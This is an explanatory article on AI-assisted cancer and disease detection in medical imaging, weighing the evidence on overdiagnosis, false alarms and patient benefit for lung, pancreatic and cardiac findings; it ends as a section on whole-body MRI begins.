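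More than half of the new lung cancers had apparently reached stage IV, meaning they had spread to distant parts of the body. This makes a large amount of overdiagnosis less likely, since a cancer that has spread is rarely harmless, but it also limits how much the patients could gain. In an older American trial with a similar result, Oken and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned about 155,000 people to yearly chest X-rays or usual care. After 13 years, the X-ray group had about 5% more lung cancers, a difference that could be due to chance, and almost the same number of lung cancer deaths (1,213 against 1,230). AI may detect fainter tumours than those radiologists did, and treatment has improved since, but only a new trial could show that these changes are enough to save lives.

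Kvak also pointed out that 45.5% of the 189 patients with usable data were outside the Czech CT screening programme's age range of 55 to 75. False alarms are more likely in patients below that range, and overdiagnosis is more likely in those above it.

### A trial of moving suspicious X-rays up the queue

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested whether AI alerts could speed up diagnosis. Their trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so they could report those first. On the other days, radiologists could still see the AI's findings but got no alert.

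Patients' reports were ready sooner on the alert days, after a median of 34 hours instead of 47. However, the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with alerts and 46 without, and the cancers were at similar stages. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to scan patients sooner when reports were ready earlier. In a previous study by some of the same researchers, staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

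Because both groups had AI, the trial can't show whether it helps radiologists find more cancers. A Korean randomised trial compared radiologists with and without AI. AJMC's *Randomized Prospective Trial Suggests AI Improves Lung Cancer Screening* (2023) reports that AI improved the detection of nodules that needed action without raising the false-positive rate, but finding more of these nodules doesn't necessarily prevent deaths.

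LungIMPACT gives a better idea of how many flags radiologists have to dismiss. The software and the radiologist's report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. The software had marked a nodule on 7,089 of these X-rays, and expert reviewers agreed with 1,306 of those marks (18%). Reviewers would probably agree with a larger share of all nodule flags, because these figures leave out the X-rays on which the software and the report agreed. Radiologists said they could dismiss most of the false alarms quickly.

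Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer after 150 of the 5,783 X-rays on which reviewers had rejected the software's nodule flag (2.6%), compared with 0.7% of the disputed X-rays on which neither the software nor the reviewers reported a nodule. Rejected flags were therefore associated with a higher risk of cancer, but they were not necessarily right, because the reviewers may have spotted some of these cancers under another label, such as "opacity".

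Acting on every disagreement would lead to many unnecessary CT scans, though. The reviewers saw nothing that needed action on 21,511 X-rays, and lung cancer diagnoses followed 57 of them. Scanning after each of these X-rays would have meant about 377 CT scans per cancer, and some of the tumours may have been too small to see at the time. The reviewers recommended a CT scan or a cancer referral for 1,231 other X-rays because of a nodule or suspected lung cancer, and about one in four led to a lung cancer diagnosis. The yield in central Europe was one in 21. Different base rates probably explain part of the gap, since family doctors often request an X-ray because of symptoms, while the central European study included people who had simply been injured.

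### The cascade after a nodule

Brims, McWilliams and colleagues (2025), in *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians*, set out how specialists in Australia and New Zealand should manage a lung nodule, which they define as a spot less than 30 mm across. For a patient whose X-ray was flagged, the cascade runs roughly as follows:

1. A CT scan shows whether there is a nodule at all. An X-ray flattens the chest into one image, so a nipple or the end of a rib can look like a nodule.
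2. The radiologist classifies it. A solid nodule hides the blood vessels behind it, a ground-glass nodule is a hazy patch through which they remain visible, and a part-solid nodule is a mixture. Certain patterns of calcium or fat mean that the nodule is benign and the patient needs no further tests.
3. Doctors look for old scans. If a solid nodule has not changed for two years, or a ground-glass or part-solid one for five, they can stop.
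4. If there are no old scans, a formula called the PanCan model estimates the risk of cancer from details of the patient and the nodule. Below 6%, the patient has another CT scan in 12 months. From 6% to 30%, the wait is three months. Above 30%, the patient goes straight to a fast-track clinic.
5. If the nodule grows, a team of specialists considers a biopsy.
6. If the biopsy shows cancer, a surgeon usually removes part of the lung, provided that the patient is fit enough and the cancer has not spread.

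Most patients finish follow-up without a biopsy, after a year or more of waiting. Biopsy and surgery carry risks. Wiener and colleagues (2011) studied 15,865 needle biopsies of lung nodules in four US states. Air leaked around the lung in 15% of patients, and 6.6% needed a chest tube to drain it. About 1% of patients who had lung surgery in the National Lung Screening Trial died within 60 days, compared with about 4% in the United States as a whole, according to the trial's researchers.

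According to *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis*, 50–60% of US patients with incidental nodules do not get the follow-up that guidelines recommend, partly because it is unclear who should arrange it. A hospital that installs AI detection without improving follow-up will find more nodules that staff then lose track of.

Brims and colleagues report that one US hospital programme for following up nodules raised the share of lung cancers diagnosed at stage 1 or 2 from 23% to 36% in its first year. Overdiagnosis could produce the same rise. If a hospital diagnosed 23 early and 77 late cancers, and the programme then found 20 more early cancers that were harmless, the early share would rise to 43 out of 120, or 36%, but there would still be 77 late cancers.

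### Fast and slow lung cancers

Doctors measure how fast a nodule grows by its doubling time, the number of days it takes to double in volume:

doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 ÷ ln(second volume ÷ first volume)

A nodule's volume rises with the cube of its diameter, so a small change in diameter means a large change in volume. If a round nodule grows from 8 mm to 9 mm in 90 days, its volume increases by 42%, which gives a doubling time of about 177 days. If it had grown to 10 mm, its volume would have nearly doubled.

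A nodule has to double in volume between five and six times to grow from 8 mm to 30 mm in diameter. This takes about 19 months at a doubling time of 100 days, which is common for a dangerous solid cancer, and more than 12 years at 800 days, which is common for a ground-glass cancer. A 78-year-old with a ground-glass cancer growing at that rate will probably die of something else, in which case finding the cancer is overdiagnosis.

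Ground-glass cancers look hazy because the cells grow along the walls of the air sacs and leave air inside them. At this stage the cancer may not have invaded the surrounding tissue. Some later develop a solid part, often a sign of invasion, so Brims and colleagues recommend five years of scans rather than two. They also advise comparing each new scan with the oldest one available, since slow growth may be invisible from one year to the next.

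Because of this mixture, doctors can't safely reduce lung cancer overdiagnosis just by looking for the disease less, as they can with thyroid cancer. Lung cancer is the leading cause of cancer death worldwide, and some patients would die if doctors ignored small nodules.

### Why the American estimate fell from 18.5% to 3%

In early results from the National Lung Screening Trial, Patz and colleagues (2014) counted 1,089 lung cancers in the CT group and 969 in the X-ray group. The excess of 120 equaled 18.5% of the 649 cancers that CT screening had detected. Over the following years, the X-ray group caught up and the excess shrank to 20 cancers, or 3% of the 649.

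The lower estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation, chance alone could change the difference between two groups of about 1,700 cancers each by more than 100 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. Some people in the X-ray group may also have had CT scans after the trial ended, which would have hidden some overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis from the X-rays themselves is less of a concern, because Oken and colleagues found few extra cancers with X-ray screening.

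Overdiagnosis also differs greatly between types of cancer, which the average doesn't show. Patz and colleagues estimated it at 79% for bronchioloalveolar carcinoma, an older name for a group of slow-growing cancers that often look like ground glass. That estimate is probably too high because it used the shorter follow-up, which is least suited to slow-growing cancers. But a higher rate for these cancers is consistent with their longer doubling times, and it suggests that populations where ground-glass cancers are common will have far more overdiagnosis than American smokers did.

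### Women who have never smoked

Taiwan, where hospitals promoted CT screening to mostly non-smoking women, appears to be such a population. Early-stage diagnoses there rose sixfold between 2004 and 2018, from 2.3 to 14.4 per 100,000 women, while late-stage diagnoses barely changed, from 18.7 to 19.3.

Lung cancer may have become more common among Taiwanese women for some other reason, such as air pollution, while screening stopped late-stage disease from rising with it. But that increase would have had to cancel out the benefit of screening almost exactly. Some of the cancers found near the end of the period might also have taken years to reach a late stage.

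In a later Taiwanese study, Chang and colleagues (2024) scanned 12,011 people who had never smoked but had a family history of lung cancer or another risk factor. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 2.6% of them, and nearly all the cancers were at the earliest stages. In the first round of the American trial, doctors diagnosed it in only about 1% of heavy smokers. Smoking greatly increases the risk of dying of lung cancer, so it seems unlikely that these non-smokers had more than twice as much dangerous disease. Many of their cancers must have been indolent or very slow-growing.

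Evidence from China also suggests overdiagnosis. Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported lung cancer in 2.1% of 8,392 hospital employees who had CT scans as part of their health checks. The share was higher in women (2.5%) than in men (1.3%), although Chinese men smoke far more and die of lung cancer more often. They counted the cancers found on the scans but did not track late-stage disease over time, so this is weaker evidence of overdiagnosis than the Taiwanese trend.

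Lung cancer can still harm women who have never smoked. At the end of the period, late-stage disease remained more common than early-stage disease in Taiwan, and the women who had it needed help.

### What AI adds on CT

A 2025 trial at Seoul National University Hospital tested AI among people who had paid for a general health check, like the Koreans who bought thyroid ultrasound. It randomly assigned 911 people without symptoms, with a mean age of 62, to have a low-dose CT scan read with or without AI. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* reports the results, shown here per 1,000 people. Lung-RADS is a standard scale for rating nodules on screening scans, and a positive rating means the nodule needs attention before the next routine scan.

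| Per 1,000 people | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported nodule | 529 | 326 |
| Lung-RADS-positive nodule | 169 | 103 |
| Advised to have a follow-up scan | 153 | 74 |
| Diagnosed with lung cancer | 0 | 0 |

AI doubled the number of people whom radiologists advised to return for more scans, but nobody in either group had been diagnosed with cancer after a median of about seven months. The radiologists ignored nodules under 4 mm, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026), so the smallest spots did not cause the increase. No benefit from the extra scans has appeared yet, but seven months is too short to judge slow-growing cancers, and with fewer than 450 people in the AI group, there could have been no diagnoses even if the true rate were as high as about 7 cancers per 1,000.

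AI can also search CT scans that doctors order for other reasons. *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) describes PINPOINT, a pilot at six hospitals in the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Portugal. The software examined scans from 65,344 patients and flagged abnormalities in 40,954 of them, or 63%. Radiologists entered 619 patients in an online system for tracking nodules, and 10 turned out to have lung cancer, all at an early stage.

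That is one cancer per 62 patients followed up and about one per 4,100 flagged. McNulty's article gives the yield as 1.6% of flagged patients, but that figure applies only to the 619 in the tracking system. The hospitals used the system inconsistently, so some patients with worrying nodules were probably never in it, and the pilot may have missed their cancers. The pilot had no control group, but the researchers plan to compare early detection with the hospitals' earlier records. That would show whether diagnoses rose but not whether anyone benefited.

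When the software flags 63% of patients, a radiologist learns very little from a flag. The software then serves as a measuring tool that runs in the background, and the radiologist still makes nearly all of the decisions.

Radiologists may also come to rely on AI. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* reports that the odds of detecting a nodule fell by about 40% when a department stopped using AI, mostly because radiologists reported fewer nodules of 5 mm or less. After a period without AI, detection rose above its original level. The drop probably mattered little for patients, because nodules that small are rarely cancer.

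### Measuring nodules and ruling out scans

AI could reduce the burden of follow-up if it measured nodule growth more reliably than people do. A radiologist measuring by hand can easily be wrong by a millimetre, and recording an unchanged 8 mm nodule as 9 mm would suggest a 42% gain in volume. Software that outlines the whole nodule and calculates its volume can avoid some of these false alarms.

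The best evidence that volume rules work comes from NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian screening trial that used an older kind of software. De Koning and colleagues (2020) reported that 2.1% of its scans in men led to a referral for suspected cancer, and that 44% of those referrals were correct. In the American trial, which judged nodules by diameter, 24% of CT scans were positive and 96% of the positives were false alarms. This comparison somewhat overstates NELSON's advantage, because another 9% of its scans were uncertain and led to a repeat scan. NELSON still sent far fewer people for investigation, and men in its CT group were 24% less likely to die of lung cancer over ten years.

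The evidence on newer AI is mostly about process. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* found that using AI volume measurements to sort patients cost less than standard care in the UK. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, describes a simulation of three ways to use AI on screening CT. Only one improved recalls, reading time and specificity compared with radiologists working alone. In it, the AI read every scan first and radiologists read only those it flagged, which cut the recall rate from 22.1% to 20.8%. The change was small, but in the opposite direction from the Seoul trial, where AI worked alongside radiologists and flagged findings they would have passed over.

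The software would also have to identify the type of nodule correctly, because a ground-glass nodule means five years of scans and a solid one means two. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* tested this on CT scans of 374 patients. Two of the tools agreed almost perfectly with radiologists about where the nodules were, but only moderately about their type (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) likewise found in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* that an FDA-cleared tool at Massachusetts General Hospital often disagreed with radiologists' reports. Radiologists also disagree with one another about nodules, so neither result proves that the software was wrong.

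### Findings outside the lung

A CT scan of the lungs also shows the heart, the upper abdomen and part of the thyroid. Gareen and colleagues (2023) found that about a third of people who had CT scans in the National Lung Screening Trial had at least one significant finding unrelated to lung cancer, most commonly emphysema and calcium in the heart's arteries. This share will probably rise because developers are building AI to search the same scans for other diseases, including pancreatic cancer.

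LungIMPACT showed something similar on plain X-rays. Among the disputed X-rays, reviewers found 4,994 that called for some action. (The abstract's figure of 6,750 seems to include 1,756 that nobody reviewed.) Only about a quarter of the 4,994 involved a lung nodule or suspected lung cancer. The reviewers referred 3,077 back to the family doctor with an incidental finding, more than twice as many as they sent on for possible lung cancer.

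The value of these findings depends on what doctors can do about them. Calcium in the heart's arteries is a sign of heart disease, and patients can take a statin, a cheap drug with few serious side effects. But many heavy smokers in their sixties should be offered a statin regardless of the scan, so finding calcium may not change their treatment. A small kidney mass is more worrying because it can lead to surgery.

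## AI search for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken for other reasons

Opportunistic screening searches a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason, so the search requires no extra appointment or radiation. Pancreatic cancer is probably the strongest candidate for this. Surgeons can cure some patients whose tumour is still small, but early tumours rarely cause symptoms. *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection* reports five-year survival of only 3–15%. Overdiagnosis is also less of a worry than with thyroid cancer, because the usual type of pancreatic cancer, ductal adenocarcinoma, is seldom indolent.

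Pancreatic cancer is hard to screen for because very few people have it. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, put the base rate at 13 per 100,000 adults. At a specificity of 99%, testing 100,000 people would cause about 1,000 false alarms and find at most 13 cancers. As Davenport's comparison of cysts and cancers illustrated, a single scan will also usually miss the short period when an aggressive pancreatic tumour is visible and still operable, however good the software is.

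### How PANDA learned to read plain CT

Radiologists normally look for pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes the tumours stand out. Many routine scans are plain, meaning without dye, and early tumours are almost invisible on them. Engineers at DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, wanted to train a neural network to find tumours on plain scans. The network needed marked examples to learn from, but radiologists could not reliably mark the tumours on those scans.

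The engineers solved this with patients who had had both kinds of scan:

1. A radiologist outlined the tumour on the contrast scan.
2. Software lined up the two scans of the same patient and copied the outline onto the plain one.
3. The network learned from the plain scans, the copied outlines and the diagnoses that pathologists had made after surgery.

The team trained the resulting model, PANDA (pancreatic cancer detection with artificial intelligence), on data from 3,208 patients. It first locates the pancreas, then checks for lesions, and finally sorts any lesion into one of eight types. Lesions here include cysts and chronic inflammation as well as cancers.

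In a comparison on 291 plain scans, PANDA's sensitivity for ductal cancer was 34 percentage points higher than the average of 33 radiologists. More than a third of the patients scanned had the cancer, so the comparison has the same weakness as the early studies of mammography software. Chest scans often cut off part of the pancreas. When the tumour was outside the image, PANDA still flagged 75% of the cancers from indirect signs, often a blocked duct that had widened.

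*阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* (陈, 2026), a Chinese feature about Alibaba's medical AI, describes such a case. PANDA flagged a widened pancreatic duct on a 75-year-old woman's lung CT. A contrast scan then showed a 1.8 cm mass, of which only 1 mm turned out to be invasive cancer. Surgery may well have saved her life, but at her age, and with so little invasive cancer, she might have died of something else first without surgery.

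### What the published 99.9% measures

Cao and colleagues' abstract gives PANDA a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for lesions in 20,530 consecutive patients at a Shanghai hospital, but the specificity comes from only 4,110 of them. The researchers first tested the software on the other 16,420 patients, where specificity was 99.0%, with 156 apparent false alarms. Specialists reviewed these and decided that 80 showed real disease in or near the pancreas. Excluding those 80 raised specificity to 99.5%. The engineers then retrained the software on its mistakes and tested it on the remaining 4,110 patients. This version reached 99.9%, or about four false alarms, again after an adjustment for real disease.

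The adjustment is fair for measuring how often PANDA flags a healthy pancreas. It is less useful for estimating the burden on patients, because someone who came in with a cough and is called back about a different pancreatic condition still has to go through the tests and the worry.

The hospital's doctors also already knew about most of the cancers. The two rounds included 76 patients with ductal cancer, and PANDA found two cancers that doctors had missed at first, or about one per 10,000 people scanned. Doctors had found one of those two by the time the researchers ran the software.

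### The Ningbo hospital

A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has used PANDA on routine scans since November 2024. The New York Times reporter Vivian Wang describes the early results in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*. The software analysed more than 180,000 chest and abdominal scans and issued about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided that about 300 of these needed follow-up. They found about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage.

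Taking two dozen as 24:

- The hospital found one cancer per 7,500 scans, or 13 per 100,000.
- One alert in 58 led to a cancer diagnosis (1.7%), and one in 100 to an early one.
- Of the patients judged to need follow-up, about one in 12 had cancer (8%).

The figure of 13 per 100,000 matches Cao and colleagues' base rate, probably by coincidence. It leaves out cancers that both the software and the doctors missed, and the patients had come to hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea, so their true base rate was presumably higher.

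Cao and colleagues predicted that about 10% of PANDA's cancer flags would be correct in the general population. The actual share was close to that after doctors reviewed the alerts, but far lower before review. A specificity of 99.9% would have produced about 180 false alarms, but there were nearly 1,400. Much of the difference arises because the sources define errors differently.

| Where | What counts as a false alarm | False alarms per 100,000 scans |
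|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, first version | A flag with no pancreatic lesion | 950 |
| Shanghai, first version | The same, leaving out other disease in or near the pancreas | 460 |
| Shanghai, upgraded version | The same, leaving out other disease in or near the pancreas | 100 |
| Ningbo, all alerts | An alert with no pancreatic cancer | 760 |
| Ningbo, after doctors' review | A follow-up with no pancreatic cancer | 150 |

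An alert about a real cyst or an inflamed pancreas counts as correct in the Shanghai figures but as a false alarm in the Ningbo figures. Zhu Kelei, who heads the Ningbo hospital's pancreatic department, told Wang that the software sometimes highlights pancreatitis. PANDA may have performed worse in Ningbo, as software often does at a new hospital, but the difference in counting means the figures do not prove it. The Ningbo figures give a better idea of the workload. Doctors there dismissed more than three alerts for each one they pursued, and Zhu said the hospital did not have enough staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up.

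A later count is harder to interpret. *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026), a Hangzhou news report, gives 84 pancreatic cancers in more than 240,000 scans by August 2026, including 43 early ones. If both counts followed the same rules, the last 60,000 scans revealed about 60 cancers, more than seven times the earlier rate. More likely, the counting rules changed, perhaps to include cancers doctors already suspected. Nobody can update the calculations above without a new figure for alerts.

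### Lives saved and needless tests

Zhu told Wang, "I think you can 100% say AI saved their lives." This may be true for some patients. Several, but fewer than two dozen, had scans that raised no concern until PANDA flagged them, and some of these patients already had symptoms that might soon have led to a diagnosis. Most people who have surgery for ductal cancer eventually relapse, even when the surgeon removes all the visible tumour. The patient in Wang's story, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer, had a neuroendocrine tumour, which is rarer and usually grows more slowly. Removing it may have saved him, but overdiagnosis is a real possibility with this kind of tumour.

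Ajit Goenka, a Mayo Clinic radiologist who is developing a competing approach, replied that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" and had costly, invasive tests, only to learn that they were healthy. If the doctors contacted only those they thought needed follow-up, this could have happened to about 276 people at most. The actual number would be lower, because some of them never got a call and some probably had a cyst or pancreatitis. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, said some tumours in the published study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. She thought the software could still be a useful backstop where specialists are scarce.

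One in 12 is a good yield for such a rare disease. By comparison, the hospitals in central Europe that searched chest X-rays found one lung cancer for every 21 X-rays selected for follow-up. The harm depends on what follow-up involves. A contrast scan is a minor burden for most people. An endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a probe down the throat to examine the pancreas from inside the stomach, is more unpleasant and may lead to a needle biopsy. Removing the head of the pancreas is one of the most dangerous common cancer operations, and a few per cent of patients die after it. Wang's report does not say how many people without cancer had biopsies or operations, the figure that would best test Goenka's objection.

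Survival figures can't settle the argument. 夏 reports that in a trial in Shanghai, 90% of patients in the screening group were alive after one year, against 49% in the control group, but does not say how the groups were formed. Lead time alone could produce much of that gap. Cao and colleagues cite a similar comparison, in which high-risk people whose cancer was found by screening lived a median of 9.8 years after diagnosis, against 1.5 years for other patients.

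### What a controlled trial would have to measure

A trial of PANDA would be unusually easy to run because the scans already exist. Researchers could randomly choose which patients' scans the software searches and leave the rest to the usual reading. They would count deaths from pancreatic cancer among everyone scanned in each group. The number of late-stage cancers would give an earlier indication of any benefit. To measure harms, they would count contrast scans, biopsies, operations for harmless lesions, and complications.

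The main obstacle to a trial is the number of people it would need. If 100 in every 100,000 people in the control group died of pancreatic cancer within five years, and the software prevented a fifth of these deaths, the trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Chinese researchers are planning a study of roughly that scale. The registry entry *AI-enhanced low-dose CT to screen for pancreatic cancer* lists an expected enrolment of 400,000 people aged 50 or over. The study is observational, and its main outcomes include the detection rate and positive predictive value, so it will give a much better estimate of how many alerts are right but won't show whether anyone lives longer. This looks like a missed opportunity, since having a random half of the scans read in the usual way would have cost very little. A smaller study of 5,000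 people, *AI-powered Early Detection for Pancreatic Cancer Via Non-contrast CT*, is also observational.

Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, looked for studies in which using AI changed the stage at diagnosis, the share of patients who could have surgery, or survival. They found none for ductal cancer, though they note that their search was not exhaustive.

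### REDMOD and the cancer nobody can see yet

Goenka's team at the Mayo Clinic is trying to detect the disease even earlier, on scans where the pancreas looks normal. Their system, REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection Model), outlines the pancreas, measures fine patterns in its texture and combines 40 of these measurements into a risk score. The team trained it on 156 scans from people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and 813 from people who were not, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

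REDMOD's examples come from people whose cancer went unnoticed at the time of the scan and developed until doctors diagnosed it, so the system should learn mostly from cancers that matter. Developers of thyroid software don't have this advantage.

The team then tested REDMOD on 63 scans from people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and 430 from other people. It flagged 73% of the future patients, a median of about 16 months before their diagnosis. Specialists reading the same scans identified about half as many. REDMOD's specificity was 81.1%, so it also flagged nearly one in five of the people without cancer. About 36% of its flags were correct, but only because one in eight scans in the test came from a future patient.

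The table applies Bayes' rule to 100,000 people at two more realistic base rates. The high-risk rate comes from Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026), which gives 3% over three years as an example of a patient's risk before the AI result.

| Group | Base rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
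| General adult population | 0.013% | 9 | 18,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| High-risk patients | 3% | 2,190 | 18,330 | 1 in 9 |

The general figure is a little too low, because it counts only people who have the cancer now, whereas REDMOD's predictions extend up to three years ahead. With a longer window the chance would be several times higher, but still well under 1%. Nobody should use REDMOD on everyone who has a CT scan, and the Mayo team doesn't propose to. The team intends it for patients such as those with newly diagnosed diabetes, which can be an early effect of the cancer. British guidelines already recommend urgent imaging for people who have new diabetes and unexplained weight loss, and those scans often look normal.

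For high-risk patients, the calculated risk of pancreatic cancer rises from 3% to 11% after an alert and falls to about 1% if there is no alert. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* reports a higher specificity of 87.5% on a separate public set of scans, which would raise the risk after an alert to 15%. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer gives a similar range of 12–15%.

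A patient with an 11% risk of pancreatic cancer within three years and a normal-looking pancreas has few options, because there is no lump to biopsy. Removing the whole pancreas as a precaution would cause lifelong diabetes, and eight out of nine such patients would not have had cancer within that time. In practice, the patient would have an MRI or an endoscopic ultrasound, perhaps blood tests, and then more scans at intervals. This could be worthwhile if the scans find the tumour during the short time when it is visible and operable. Otherwise, the alert mainly means that the patient knows about the risk for longer. The Mayo team is now following patients at elevated risk in a prospective study, AI-PACED, which will record false positives and clinical outcomes as well as cancers found.

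### Pancreatic cysts

Looking more closely at the pancreas turns up more cysts. Laffan and colleagues reported in 2008 that 2.6% of 2,832 adults who had CT scans had an unsuspected pancreatic cyst. At that rate, 100,000 scans would show about 2,600 people with cysts and 13 with cancer. Most of these cysts never cause trouble, but a few types can become cancer, so doctors often recommend years of follow-up scans.

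In the larger Shanghai round, PANDA detected 26 lesions that doctors had not reported at first. Thirteen were cysts or similar benign growths, six were pancreatitis, and only one was ductal cancer. Of the 28 lesions that PANDA missed in that round, 25 were benign cysts, mostly under 1 cm. Lowering the reporting threshold would therefore mostly have added more small cysts.

AI might help more by identifying which cysts doctors can leave alone. In Touch with Science's *AI could help gauge cancer risk* (2026) describes a model that Haj Mirzaian and colleagues built from the records of 8,707 patients with cysts at ten US hospitals. The model uses the radiologist's written report rather than the image, and combines details such as cyst size and duct width with the patient's medical history. Among scans on which the radiologist had not already described a suspicious mass, it flagged about 82% of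 those followed within a year by pancreatic cancer or a high-grade precancerous change, and about 9% of the others.

If 5 in every 1,000 such scans were followed by one of these diagnoses within a year, the model would flag 4 of the 5, along with about 90 other scans, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. Of the 900 or so patients it didn't flag, about 1 would be diagnosed in that time. The model's main use would be to reassure people, and it would reduce harm only if doctors scanned unflagged patients less often. One year is also a short follow-up for cysts, because some take many years to become cancer. The researchers used past records. Patients whose doctors were already worried probably had more tests and therefore more diagnoses, which may make the model look better than it is.

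### Coronary calcium, where the response can be a pill

Calcium in the arteries of the heart shows up white on an ordinary chest CT, and the more there is, the higher the risk of a heart attack. AI software can measure it without another scan. Unlike pancreatic cancer, coronary calcium is common in older people, and doctors usually prescribe a statin for it, which lowers cholesterol.

Sandhu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, NOTIFY-1, published in 2023. They ran an algorithm over old chest scans at Stanford, had radiologists confirm the calcium, and selected 173 patients who had no known heart disease and were not taking a statin. The researchers sent one group of patients and their doctors a message about the calcium, with a picture of it. Within six months, 51% of those patients had a statin prescription, compared with 7% of the group that got no message.

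The trial was too small and short to measure heart attacks, so the evidence that patients benefit comes from large statin trials, in which each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol prevented about a fifth of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Direct evidence from treating people because of their calcium is weaker. Arad and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 1,005 people with high calcium scores to a statin with vitamins or to placebo. Over about four years, 6.9% of the treated group and 9.9% of the placebo group had a cardiovascular event, a difference that could be due to chance. DANCAVAS, a Danish trial of more than 46,000 men published in 2022, invited some of them to a package of heart and artery tests that included a calcium scan. Within about five and a half years, 12.6% of the invited men and 13.1% of the others had died. That difference also narrowly missed statistical significance,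 and other tests in the package may have contributed to it.

Overdiagnosis is probably very common with coronary calcium, because many people who have it would never have a heart attack, but it does much less harm than overdiagnosis in the pancreas. A patient who takes a statin unnecessarily may have muscle aches or a slightly higher risk of diabetes, but can stop taking it, whereas removing a pancreas can't be undone. But in NOTIFY-1, 15% of the notified group had further tests for coronary disease, compared with 2% of the others, and such tests can lead to stents that a person without symptoms may not need.

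### Testing one scan for many diseases

Developers are now building models that look for many diseases at once. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) introduces Percival, which Penn researchers trained on roughly 400,000 CT scans from about 50,000 patients. It can run in the background and look for signs of conditions from chronic kidney disease to pancreatic cancer. The researchers have not yet used it in patient care and hope to begin testing it early in 2027. Their announcement does not include a false alarm rate. Alibaba's DAMO RADAR, published in *Science* in September 2026, covers 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs.

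False alarms add up quickly in such a system. If a model tests for k diseases with the same specificity for each, and its errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − specificity^k

| Diseases tested | Specificity of 99% each | Specificity of 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 146 | 77% | 14% |

To keep the share of people with any false alarm at 1% across 146 diseases, each test would need a specificity of about 99.993% if errors were independent. Real errors are not independent, because one odd shadow may set off several flags in the same person. Fewer people would therefore have a false alarm, but the average number of false flags per person would still be about 1.5 at a specificity of 99%.

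Few models are that specific. According to 夏, DAMO RADAR's average AUC has recently reached 0.95. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to one without it. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.95 that catches 80% of cases has a specificity of about 93%. At that specificity, checking for 146 conditions would produce about ten false flags per patient. 夏 also says DAMO RADAR is not yet suitable for screening large numbers of people without symptoms. It needs contrast scans, which patients usually have because a doctor suspects something.

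Testing for ten equally rare diseases instead of one, with the same accuracy for each, produces ten times as many false alarms but also ten times as many correct diagnoses, so the average flag is just as likely to be right. A hospital therefore can't tell from the totals whether a model is worth using. It has to judge each disease separately, because a few useful searches can make the average look good even when many others are useless.

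Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, has early results from a system that searches plain CT scans for several cancers and other serious diseases. *一次CT多种疾病同步筛查* (王, 吴 and 张, 2026) reports that the system analysed 145,900 scans between May and October 2026 and rated more than 3,400 as high risk and about 10,500 as medium risk. Doctors confirmed 130 cancers or critical illnesses. The system flagged 9.5% of scans, about twelve times the rate in Ningbo, and roughly one flag in 107 led to a serious diagnosis. Even if all 130 diagnoses came from the high-risk group, only one in 26 high-risk flags would have led to one. Some patients may still have been waiting for tests. China takes more than 100 million plain CT scans a year, so at the same rates, nationwide use would produce over 9 million flags and about 90,000 serious diagnoses a year.

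The published total does not separate the 130 diagnoses by disease, and the right response differs greatly from one disease to another. A tear in the wall of the aorta can kill within hours, and surgeons can often repair it. 陈 reports that another Alibaba model, which looks for such tears on plain scans, reduced the share that doctors missed at first from 48.8% to 4.8%. Many false alarms would be acceptable in emergency patients with pain in the chest, back or belly, because the base rate of tears is fairly high in this group and delay is dangerous. The same number of false alarms would be much harder to justify for small pancreatic cysts in people who came in for a check-up.

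## Whole-body MRI for people without symptoms

Several companies now sell whole-body MRI scans to people who have no medical reason to have one. The customer lies in the scanner for about an hour and gets a report on most of the organs in the body. MRI uses no ionizing radiation, so the scan itself is close to harmless. The risk comes from the follow-up tests and treatment it may lead to.

### What the companies sell and what the AI does

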